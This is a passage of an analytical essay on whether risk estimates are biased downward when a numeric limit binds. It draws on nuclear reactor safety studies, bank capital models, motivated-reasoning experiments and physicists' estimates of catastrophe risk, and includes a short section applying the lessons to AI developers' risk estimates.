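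In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. It also said that the peer review had been inadequate and that nobody should use the study's absolute figures uncritically. The NRC still said that the study contained important insights, so the New York Times exaggerated when it reported that the agency had revoked its support. Murley, who had kept the notebook, recalled that the decision had a "chilling effect on the staff", according to the NRC.

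Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. After a pump failed, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The controls indicated that the valve was closed, and the operators later shut down the pumps that were circulating water through the core. It was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had identified as a major risk. The official investigations recommended more use of risk assessment, and the NRC gradually took it up again.

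Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group who later ran the NRC's research office, said in 2015 that the study's frequencies were "more or less right" and that it had missed no important accident sequences. Bartel quotes him but also lists faults that are hard to reconcile with his praise. The team had dealt poorly with fires and earthquakes and, like other early analysts, had considered only reactors running at full power.

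The accident record is too short to show the true rate of core melts, but it supports Rasmussen's figure over the one his sponsors expected. At the sponsors' figure of 1 in a million per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in the 3,840 reactor-years of American experience described earlier would have been 0.4 percent. At Rasmussen's 1 in 17,000, it would have been 20 percent.

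## Whether estimates fall when a limit binds

The Reactor Safety Study was one estimate made for one sponsor, so it can't show whether risk estimates in general lean towards the answer somebody wants. To test that, researchers have to compare many estimates with second estimates by people who have less at stake, or with what later happened. For reactors, they mostly have only the second estimates. Banks are much better to study because some loans default every year, so researchers can compare the banks' estimates with actual defaults.

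### Owners' figures and the regulator's

When NRC inspectors find that a plant has broken a safety rule, the agency and the owner may each calculate how much the violation raised the core damage frequency. The NRC uses its own plant models and rates the violation green, white, yellow or red, in increasing order of severity. In *Atomic Speedometers*, Lochbaum (2015) compared the two sets of figures for yellow and red violations since 2000. The NRC's figure was always higher. In the closest match, a violation involving a backup shutdown facility at the Oconee plant, it was twice the owner's. For a flood protection violation at Watts Bar, it was nearly 800 times the owner's.

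Lochbaum compared only violations that the NRC had rated as serious, and that rating depends on the NRC's own estimate. A violation that the owner thought dangerous but the NRC thought minor would probably have been rated green or white and left out of the comparison. The result is therefore weaker support than it looks for the critics, who expect outsiders to get higher numbers than owners.

Selection of this kind can create a large gap between two honest analysts. Suppose that the true risks of violations vary, and that the NRC and the owners make independent errors in estimating them. The risks and both sets of errors are lognormal with a standard deviation of 1.4 on the logarithmic scale, the spread used earlier. The logarithm of the NRC's estimate then has a variance of 1.4² + 1.4², or 3.92, and a standard deviation of 1.98. Among the 2 percent of violations with the highest NRC estimates,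 it is on average 2.42 standard deviations, or 4.8, above its mean. Half of the variance comes from error, so on average half of that excess is error too, and the owners don't share it:

typical gap = e^(4.8 ÷ 2) = 11

The NRC's figure would typically be 11 times the owner's, even though neither side is biased. In ten such cases, the chance that the NRC's figure would be at least double the owner's every time is about one in six, and the chance that at least one gap would be as large as the one at Watts Bar is 7 percent. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, selection would produce a typical gap of only 1.5. So Lochbaum's comparison is evidence of bias only if honest estimates differ much less than this example assumes. Comparing the figures for all violations, including the green ones, would avoid the problem.

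The gap is also older than the NRC's safety goals. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, took ten of the yellow and red violations and found that the owners' figures averaged 12.7 percent of the NRC's. For the ten most serious incidents between 1969 and 1979, the industry's figures had averaged 11.8 percent, so he concluded that the gap had hardly narrowed. But one of those ten was Three Mile Island, where both sides put the chance of core damage at 100 percent because it had happened. Without it, the other nine average only 2 percent:

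(10 × 11.8 − 100) ÷ 9 = 2

On these figures, the gap has narrowed from about fiftyfold to about eightfold. The industry made the older estimates before the NRC adopted its goals in 1986, so the goals can't have caused the earlier gap. Critics of numeric limits might have expected the gap to grow after 1986. Better data and models may have outweighed any new temptation to estimate low, and owners had other reasons to want low figures all along.

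A dispute in 2000 produced some evidence about the owners' ordinary estimates, rather than their estimates for serious violations. In *Failing the Grade*, Lochbaum argued that risk studies make workers look too reliable. Human performance accounted for 5 to 8 percent of the risk in the studies, but for more than 90 percent, on average, of the importance of 20 real incidents examined by a government laboratory. He also described an analysis of the used fuel pool at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which assumed that workers would start restoring the cooling when the water reached 125 degrees Fahrenheit, although they had no instruments to measure the temperature. He estimated that this assumption lowered the calculated probability at least tenfold. However, the NRC had commissioned that analysis, not the plant's owner, which makes it an awkward example for him.

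The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards replied in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*. It conceded that some owners had made "very optimistic assumptions about human error probabilities", but said that NRC reviewers had spotted these immediately. It also denied that analysts treat the reactor pressure vessel as unbreakable. Analysts leave out its failure because they expect it to happen well under five times in a million reactor-years, less than a twentieth of the NRC's goal.

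The committee's figures on design errors support Lochbaum. About 8 percent of the design violations reported in 1990 had some safety significance, compared with the 1 percent in 1998 that Apostolakis cited. The 1990 rate suits Lochbaum's 3,540 errors better because they date from 1985 to 1994. It implies that about 280 of them had some safety significance, whereas the 1998 rate implies about 35.

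The committee's best evidence against a general bias is a comparison by NRC researchers of the owners' estimates with the plants' operating records, which found the estimates sometimes too high and sometimes too low. This would count against the critics if the two errors were about equally common, but the committee doesn't say how often each occurred. The comparison also covers only events common enough to leave a record, and analysts have the least freedom in estimating those. The committee admitted that some risk studies were deficient but doubted that they would affect decisions, because the NRC examines a study more closely when more depends on it. If it does, studies get more scrutiny when there is more temptation to bias them.

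### Estimates that set a bank's capital

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Riskier loans require more capital. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany put into effect in 2007, banks could calculate the risk with their own models once a regulator had approved the models. The main input is the borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The rule works much like a numeric risk limit, because a bank's capital limits how much estimated risk it can take on.

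*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) relies on Germany's gradual introduction of the system. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 chose to use their own models, and regulators approved the models for one group of loans at a time, over several years. Meanwhile, the banks also estimated default risk for loans still under the old rules, where the estimate had no effect on capital. The table compares the two kinds of loans at these 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

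| | Loans where the estimate set the capital | Loans where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks estimated lower risk where the estimates counted, yet more of those borrowers defaulted. The banks also charged those borrowers higher interest, which suggests that someone at the bank knew the loans were risky, although Behn and colleagues could work out interest rates for only a small share of the loans.

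The two columns cover different firms, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where only one bank's estimate counted toward its required capital. Both banks estimated the same firm's chance of default, but the estimate that counted was 22 to 29 percent lower. Correcting this would raise the required capital for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

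Banks with less spare capital also gave lower estimates than banks with more for the same firm in the same year. Those with capital ratios below 9.9 percent clearly underestimated defaults, while those above 16.7 percent overestimated them. This evidence comes closest to a direct test of whether estimates fall when a limit binds, and it supports the critics.

Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 percent more, for the unsecured part of these loans. This figure probably overstates the effect of the incentive. They calculated it after sorting the loans into quarters by estimated risk, and €24.4 billion of the total comes from the quarter with the lowest estimates, where the banks predicted that 0.06 percent of borrowers would default and 0.53 percent did. As with Lochbaum's violations, a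 group selected for its low estimates will include many that are low by chance. Chance can't explain all of the shortfall, because even in the quarter with the highest estimates, more borrowers defaulted than the banks had predicted.

If the banks had only been improving their models, the estimates should have moved closer to the actual default rates. The models used to set capital requirements were slightly better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, but their estimates were too low overall. This could have happened without gaming, because a bank whose model is too optimistic about a firm will tend to offer it the best terms and win its business. Banks would then lend most to the firms whose risk they underestimate. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this, but they point out that the banks charged higher interest on these loans.

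The banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when the new rules took effect. Regulators would have noticed if they had. But estimates for loans made in the year after the change understated 2009 defaults by 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made the year before, and there was no such difference where the rules did not use the estimates. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as a loan officer's doubts about a firm's managers; a loan officer could do that without thinking of it as cheating.

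Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They studied 14,870 large loans made jointly by groups of banks, and compared 15 banks' estimates from 2010 to 2013 with the median estimate for the same loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25 percent below the median and another's 69 percent above it. For each percentage point lower a bank's capital ratio was, its estimate of a loan's chance of default was 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the typical 0.7 percent estimate.

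Plosser and Santos found that the same bank's estimates also fell, relative to other banks', when its own capital ratio fell. This suggests that banks with little capital report lower estimates not just because they are bolder and worry less about their borrowers. The link was stronger for privately owned borrowers, about which outsiders know less. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained the interest rates they charged less well, as if the banks had set rates using information that they left out of their reports.

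These results are weaker than the German ones in one respect, because Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates with each other and not with actual defaults, so the lowest estimates could have been the most accurate. Some of the banks were also still trying out their models, so their estimates did not yet affect their official capital requirements. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks' estimates for the same loans differed substantially, but that only a few banks were consistently high or low. Much of the variation may be honest disagreement, with incentives having a smaller effect.

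Risk in one part of a bank can affect risk estimates in another. According to *A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting*, banks reported lower risk on their loans when their trading risk was higher, especially if they were short of capital.

### Trading losses and JPMorgan's new model

Trading provides a faster check, because a bank learns every day how much it has made or lost. Banks report value at risk, which is usually the loss they expect to exceed on one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should average about 0.63 losses above value at risk per quarter. Taking more risk shouldn't change that average, because the bank should then report a higher value at risk.

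*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counts excess losses at 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, using 497 quarterly observations. The average was 0.54 per quarter, so the models look accurate overall. But when a bank started a quarter with capital one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more excess losses that quarter. Banks averaged 0.09 excess losses per quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 during the crisis of 2007–2009, and 0.15 afterwards. The models seem to have overstated risk in calm years, as people who think estimates are usually too cautious would expect.

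A bank with an outdated model might have lost money in the crisis, run short of capital, and then had more excess losses because it was still using the same model. To separate this from deliberate underreporting, Begley and colleagues used a rule that increases a bank's capital requirement after five excess losses in a year. Banks just past that threshold had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just short of it. They argue that a model shouldn't suddenly get worse at the fifth loss, but the incentive to underreport changes because a bank past the threshold already faces much of the penalty for being caught. However, excess losses were so rare outside the crisis that this evidence must come mainly from those three years.

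They also found a likely way that banks keep their estimates low. A bank should raise its value-at-risk estimate after turbulent markets, but banks with little capital raised theirs less than other banks did. Analysts have to choose how much weight to give recent turbulence, and they can defend several choices.

JPMorgan, the largest American bank, made a more abrupt change. Its Chief Investment Office managed $350 billion in surplus deposits, and in early 2012 the office's London traders bet heavily on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bet lost at least $6.2 billion that year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

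In January, the unit was over its value-at-risk limit and had pushed the whole bank over its own. Analysts had concluded that the existing model overstated the risk, and late that month the bank hurriedly adopted a new one. This immediately halved the credit portfolio's value at risk, bringing the unit back within its limit. The unit went on to make much riskier trades. The bank had not obtained the approval it needed from its regulator. These details come from a passage of the Senate report in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013).

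Even if the analysts were right that the old model was too cautious, the bank should have reconsidered the limit when it changed the model. If a model shows twice the true risk, a limit of 100 on its scale allows a true risk of 50. Switching to an accurate model and keeping the limit at 100 doubles the risk traders can take. The Senate investigators criticized the bank for failing to lower the limit.

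Demos, an American advocacy group, noted that good practice is to run a new model alongside the old one for several months, which JPMorgan did not do. Running both would have let the bank see which model fitted its actual losses before it relied on the lower figure. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reported that the bank restated its value at risk in May 2012 using the previous year's method, which suggests it no longer considered the new model an improvement.

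The evidence of gaming is much stronger in JPMorgan's case than at Watts Bar, where the Tennessee Valley Authority's revision also brought an estimate just inside a limit. JPMorgan changed its model during a breach and skipped both a trial period and the regulator's approval. Staff had also often proposed changes to other risk measures that would have lowered the results. The Senate investigators could establish this because they had nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. Statistical studies like those of Behn, Plosser and Begley can show that estimates are biased in the direction banks want, but not what the people making them were thinking.

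When the unit broke other risk limits, the bank mostly ignored the breach or raised the limit rather than changing the model.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies that set their own limits are much like JPMorgan, whose managers controlled the limit and the model and decided whether to replace the model. A company under a legal limit would be more like the German banks, which needed a regulator's approval for each model. Approval didn't prevent the underestimates. Regulators had to check hundreds of models, usually one at a time, so each check covered too few defaults to reveal a modest bias. They also couldn't see the interest rates that might have alerted them to the bias.

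Private information matters for AI too. American banks with little capital understated risk most for borrowers that outsiders knew least about, and an AI developer usually knows far more about its unreleased model than any regulator does. The incentive to underestimate could also be stronger than in banking, because a slightly lower estimate saves a bank only a little capital but could determine whether an AI company may release a model.

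The main difference is that there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the one for loan defaults. Behn and colleagues could detect a shift of about 25 percent because thousands of borrowers defaulted and several banks had assessed the same firms. The banks also had to check their models against defaults every year, which probably helped keep the shift small. Nobody could check an estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe that way. The bank studies therefore give good reason to expect pressure on AI estimates, but they don't show how far the estimates would move.

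Researchers could still ask several teams to estimate the risk of the same AI model, as Plosser and Santos did with loans. The researchers would need to include models that nobody considers dangerous, or they would repeat the mistake in Lochbaum's comparison. They could also look for an equivalent of the loans' interest rates, such as the premium a developer pays to insure against the harm it has told the regulator is unlikely.

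## Deliberate manipulation or self-deception

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study left more direct evidence of motive than most bank records do, because one of its analysts wrote down what the team was considering. The team had to decide how to treat quality control, the inspections meant to catch faulty parts and bad workmanship. If the inspections were poor, reactors might be less reliable than the study assumed.

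In two memos to the team's leaders, E. Gilbert described the options. Under Approach A, the team would look only for evidence that reactor makers, plant owners and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) were controlling quality adequately. Under Approach B, which Gilbert preferred, the team would examine the defects that the AEC's auditors had found.

Daniel Ford, the executive director of the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the 1978 review group that the memos showed deliberate dishonesty. He said the team had closed its mind to data that might cast doubt on reactor safety. Lewis and colleagues interviewed Gilbert and found another memo that seemed to put Approach B into practice. They judged the charge of dishonesty "without merit", but wrote that the team's serious consideration of Approach A "deserves strong disapprobation". They also refused to treat the incident as evidence about the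 honesty of the whole study. One member of the group, the physicist Frank von Hippel, dissociated himself from this section of the report.

The group was right that considering a dishonest method is not the same as using it, but it was too generous about Approach B. Gilbert recommended B as a way "to reach a finding" that the auditors had caught every major defect and that somebody had then dealt with it, so he had a conclusion in mind before the team examined the records. He also worried that because audit reports contain mostly bad news, readers might suspect the truth was even worse.

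The final study left out a long draft section on quality control. The team said that the section was not relevant to the task, but Gilbert told the reviewers that the team's leaders had been right to omit it because opponents of nuclear power could misuse it. He thought the material showed how competent the government's inspectors were. Gilbert seems to have sincerely believed that quality control was good, and to have approved of withholding facts that might persuade other people that it wasn't. Evidence that someone deliberately selected facts is therefore not enough to show that they lied about their conclusion, since people can also do this to support a conclusion they honestly hold.

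The right remedy depends on whether the analyst is lying or self-deceived. The threat of punishment may be enough to get an honest report from an analyst who reports a risk of 1 in 20,000 while privately believing it is 1 in 5,000. No threat would change the report if the analyst has come to believe the lower figure.

### How people come to believe the answer they want

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) explains how wanting a conclusion can lead someone to believe it. People who want an accurate answer tend to use the methods they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer tend to use the memories and methods most likely to produce it. But they can believe that answer only if they find a justification that seems reasonable.

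The analyst in the earlier pump example could sincerely settle on a failure chance of 0.26 instead of 0.35, but not on 0.001, because the operating records would rule it out. On Kunda's account, self-deception should therefore distort estimates most where analysts have the most modelling freedom. But a careful liar should follow the same pattern, because they also need a number they can defend. American banks short of capital understated risk most for privately owned borrowers, which fits both explanations.

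Experiments can separate deliberate manipulation from self-deception, because researchers can remove the reasons to lie and see whether the bias remains. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One person played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Before bargaining over a settlement, both predicted how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded. In a 1995 version that Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, they earned a small reward, an extra dollar, for coming within $5,000 of the judge's figure of $30,560, and nothing for exaggerating. The plaintiffs' predictions were still almost twice as high as the defendants' on average, as Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating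 Convergence*.

The 1995 experiment also varied whether people learned which side they were on before reading the testimony or only after reading it and making their predictions. Once the bargaining began, both groups had the same reasons to bluff. Those who knew their side while reading reached fewer settlements, which suggests that they had interpreted the evidence differently and were not simply bargaining harder.

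This result has held up only partly. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Their statistical analysis shifted most of the weight of evidence to the hypothesis that the timing has no effect. They still call the replication successful, which seems to overstate their findings.

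The bias in predictions seems more robust than its effect on settlements. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 law students who argued randomly assigned sides of a real insider-trading case in a mock Supreme Court hearing. In an anonymous survey immediately afterwards, more than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. Most of the students had first seen the case less than an hour earlier.

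Spamann doubts that "motivated" is the right word for this, because the bias persists after the role ends, when people no longer have a reason to want one side to win. People may find a case more convincing after they have built it. If so, a company can't make its risk analysts neutral just by paying them a fixed salary. An engineer who has spent a year building the case that a reactor is safe may overrate that case even if she gains nothing from the result.

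### Auditors and private valuations

Auditors are in much the same position as a risk analyst whose employer has to meet a limit, because the company whose accounts they check pays them and accounting rules often leave room for judgement. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases in which the rules did not clearly settle the right treatment. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor.

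The auditors had no money at stake, so the difference is hard to explain as a calculated lie. They also had unusual reasons to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". When they had to work out the correct figures themselves, the difference between the two groups was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

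Moore and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out whether people believe their biased judgements. The participants were paid volunteers, not auditors. Each experiment had 112 people in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first gave public advice on its price, then a valuation that only the experimenter would see. An agent earned $3 if this second figure was within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million.

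The researchers varied how they paid the agents in one experiment and how well the agents knew their clients in the other. The public figures in this table are the midpoints between the most that agents said a buyer should pay and the least they said a seller should accept.

| Average figure, in millions of dollars | Sellers' agents | Buyers' agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on pay: public advice | 18.1 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
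| Experiment on pay: private valuation | 17.6 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| Experiment on relationships: public advice | 18.1 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| Experiment on relationships: private valuation | 16.5 | 11.3 | 5.2 |

If the agents had been lying in public, both sides' private valuations should have moved close to $14 million. In the experiment on pay, the gap between the two sides was no smaller in private than in public. In the experiment on relationships, it shrank by about 30 percent, so some of the public difference there may have been salesmanship. These estimates are rough, because price advice is not quite the same as a valuation and each experiment had only 56 agents.

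The agents recognized some bias in themselves but badly underestimated it. In the experiment on pay, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their private valuation by $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for about an eighth of the actual gap between the two groups' valuations. The agents could also bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. In the experiment on relationships, 57 percent took the bet, although only 25 percent were that close.

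Agents who earned a flat fee were about as biased as those whose pay depended on the price, and getting to know the client made no clear difference either. With so few agents in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some agents may also have repeated their public position in private to avoid looking like hypocrites, even at the risk of losing $3. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this explanation, and reply that working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly.

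### Strategic lies or honest optimism

A similar dispute about the cost of large construction projects has lasted decades. The project researcher Bent Flyvbjerg argues that promoters of railways and roads often understate costs deliberately to win approval. He notes that forecasts have been too low for generations, although honest forecasters should have learned from earlier overruns. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a more innocent explanation, the planning fallacy. People forecast a project by imagining how their own plan will unfold instead of checking how similar projects turned out, so they overlook most of the things that could go wrong.

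Forecasters can repeat an error for decades without knowing that they are making it, which weakens Flyvbjerg's point about learning. Babcock and colleagues explain that even experienced litigants may stay biased because they can blame each loss on an unfair judge, and so would have to lose many times before they suspected their own judgement. A promoter whose tunnel costs twice the forecast can similarly blame difficult rock.

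German banks gave lower risk estimates for the same firm when the estimate affected their required capital. The planning fallacy can't explain this difference, because it should affect a forecaster whether or not anything depends on the forecast. Either the banks lied or the incentive changed what their staff believed.

Some evidence suggests that incentives can produce mistakes that look innocent. In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2019) ran three sets of experiments with more than 4,200 people and found that those with a selfish motive made the kind of errors that researchers usually blame on limited mental ability. Without the motive, the errors disappeared or shrank greatly. An analyst who overlooks an accident scenario may therefore seem careless, even though they would have noticed it if it had lowered the estimate.

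### Signs of a lie

Someone who lies about a risk estimate publishes one figure and acts on another, so an investigator should look for decisions that make sense only if the published figure is wrong. German banks, for example, charged higher interest on loans they had rated as safer, which is a possible sign of lying. However, the employees who set interest rates may not be the ones who build risk models, and the two groups can disagree about a borrower without anyone lying. The evidence of deliberate manipulation would be much stronger if the same analyst gave a colleague one figure and the regulator another.

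Discarded calculations are harder to interpret. An analyst might discard four of five models because only the fifth passes, or because the other four have real faults. The reasons for rejecting them help show which happened. If the analyst rejected the models with high estimates for a fault that the low one shares, the choice was biased, though the analyst may not have noticed. If the analyst deleted the high results or denied that they existed, self-deception is a poor explanation. The missing section on quality control is ambiguous by this test. The team's stated reason differed from Gilbert's, but he was not one of the leaders who made the decision, and they may have had their own reasons.

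Paying for accuracy is the clearest test, because it gives liars a reason to reveal what they believe. It normally requires a correct answer to check the estimate against, and nobody has one for the yearly chance of a core melt or an AI catastrophe. Moore and colleagues also lacked a certain answer, so they paid for closeness to a panel's opinion. A regulator could likewise offer a company's analysts a bonus for predicting what an outside team will estimate for the same reactor or AI model. If the analysts predicted a figure far above their own, they might privately doubt their own estimate, or they might just think the outsiders are too pessimistic, so the regulator would still have to ask them why.

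### Why penalties deter lying but not self-deception

Suppose that a company saves $50 million if it understates a risk, and that it would have a 5 percent chance of being caught. A company that cares only about money will lie unless:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from lying

The penalty therefore has to exceed $1 billion. That is a very large fine, but raising it makes lying less attractive. Analysts who believe their estimate don't think they are lying, so they see almost no chance of being caught. Multiplying the penalty by ten leaves the punishment they expect close to zero and doesn't change their estimate.

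After a series of accounting scandals, the United States raised the criminal penalties for accounting fraud in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Moore and colleagues object that this approach assumes auditors know when they are biased. They add that even for an auditor who does know, a client's anger is immediate and certain, whereas prosecution is unlikely and would come years later. Some accounting researchers think the fear of lawsuits is strong enough to keep auditors honest. The experiments can't refute this view, since none of the participants faced punishment for fraud.

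A penalty for being wrong might do more than a penalty for lying, since on Kunda's account people who want to be accurate use better methods. But they may have to want accuracy early. The agents in the valuation experiments learned that accuracy would be rewarded only after they had argued for their client, and by then they could no longer assess the evidence afresh. A penalty for error also deters only if someone is likely to discover the error, which is seldom true of estimates for very rare accidents.

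Telling people about the bias doesn't work either. Spamann reminded some of the law students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect. In earlier work, Babcock and colleagues found that people warned about the bias expected their opponents to show it but thought they themselves were immune.

Something more specific did help. Babcock and colleagues ran the motorcycle case again with 98 business students and asked half of the pairs to write down the weaknesses in their own case before making their predictions. The results were:

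| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs who listed their weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs who failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

The remaining gap of $4,676 is small enough to be due to chance. The instructions may have exaggerated the benefit of the writing, because they also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants that judges often award more than defendants expect. Some students may have adjusted their predictions only because of those statements. Still, earlier warnings had no effect, so the writing probably contributed to the benefit.

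This exercise would not stop a liar, who already knows the weaknesses and is hiding them. A regulator that can't tell lying from self-deception therefore needs measures against both, but these measures can interfere with each other. For example, a heavy penalty for knowingly understating a risk gives analysts a reason not to look for evidence that would raise the estimate or write down their doubts. The 1978 reviewers could examine Approach A only because Gilbert had put it in a memo.

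## Estimates of world-ending risk in physics

Physicists have more than once had to judge whether a project they wanted to carry out might destroy all life on Earth. Nobody had given them a numeric limit, so they both estimated the risk and decided how much was acceptable.

### Compton's three in a million

During the Second World War, physicists working on the American atomic bomb wondered whether its heat might start a nuclear chain reaction in the air or the sea. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, and Robert Oppenheimer feared Germany would build a bomb first, so they decided to continue while trying to quantify the danger. The famous figure of three in a million comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in The American Weekly in March 1959. In her account, Compton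 would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been higher than that, but calculation put it slightly lower.

Nobody seems to have calculated the estimate in Buck's story, though it falls just under the limit, as critics of numeric limits would expect. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) compares the story with a 1946 Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, who worked out how fast burning nitrogen would release energy and how fast the hot air would lose it as radiation. The losses always exceeded the gains, by a factor of about 1.6 at the most dangerous temperature. To get a probability from this ratio of energies, somebody would have had to estimate the chance that the calculation was wrong by more than that factor. The report mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, but gives no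 figure for it.

In 2000, Kent put the question to Hans Bethe, who had been central to the wartime calculations. Bethe replied through a colleague that nobody could derive a meaningful probability from the analysis, because a bomb could not create the necessary conditions. He thought Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe was recalling events from more than 50 years earlier, but the 1946 report supports his account.

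Buck may have misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks she probably didn't, since Compton never corrected a story that made him look willing to risk humanity's survival. But Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which seems inconsistent with tolerating a three-in-a-million risk.

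If Bethe was right, the reported figure greatly exaggerated the risk, so this is a poor example of an estimate lowered to meet a limit. Compton or Buck more likely attached a number afterwards to a decision physicists had made on other grounds.

### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start a machine that would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm fears that the machine would create a black hole, and drew attention to another danger, the strangelet. The laboratory's director then appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the possible disasters.

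A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of nuclear matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract a nucleus, absorb it, and keep growing until it had turned the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius. The panel's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), gave theoretical reasons why this was very unlikely. Strangelets would probably be unstable or positively charged, and a collision would be far too hot to form one. In one model, each extra proton or neutron makes a strangelet 50 times less likely, and each strange quark makes it five times less likely. For a small dangerous strangelet, which needs 18 extra particles and 22 strange quarks, the chance per collision is:

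(1/50)^18 × (1/5)^22 = about 10^-46

Over the collider's planned ten years, that comes to 2 in 10^35. Like General Electric's estimate for reactor shutdowns, this figure is the product of many small numbers, and it is only as reliable as the model used to get them.

The panel therefore also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years without destroying it. If N of those collisions were enough like the collider's, the chance of disaster per collision is probably not much more than 1/N. The collider would produce 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so:

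upper bound on the risk = 2 × 10^11 ÷ N

The value of N depends on which collisions count. This table uses the figures in the panel's revised report, which allow for strangelets breaking up before they come to rest. The last column shows each bound multiplied by the world's population at the time, six billion.

| Collisions on the Moon that count | N | Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
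|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energies | 10^22 | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Heavy nuclei like gold on iron, at lower energies | 10^17 | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, at the collider's energy | 2 × 10^16 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Heavy nuclei like gold on iron, at the collider's energy | 2 × 10^11 | No useful bound | |

Busza and colleagues preferred the first row, because they thought lower energies would favour strangelets and that iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. Kent replied in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) that a bound this small is convincing only if its assumptions are all but certain. These figures are upper bounds, not estimates, and, as Kent stressed, the true risk may well be zero.

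A second group, which included two physicists from the European laboratory CERN, found a flaw in the Moon argument. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up. In the collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Strangelets from those collisions would end up in new stars and blow them up, but a typical galaxy has only about five stellar explosions per thousand years. From that rate, they calculated that the collider had at most a 2 in a billion chance per year of destroying the Earth. They called the bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years.

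### How the physicists judged their own numbers

Kent pointed out that this conclusion was wrong. A risk of 2 in a billion per year, repeated for 500 million years, gives a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven report contained a similar mistake, claiming "a comfortable margin of error" for bounds as high as 1 in 10,000 over ten years.

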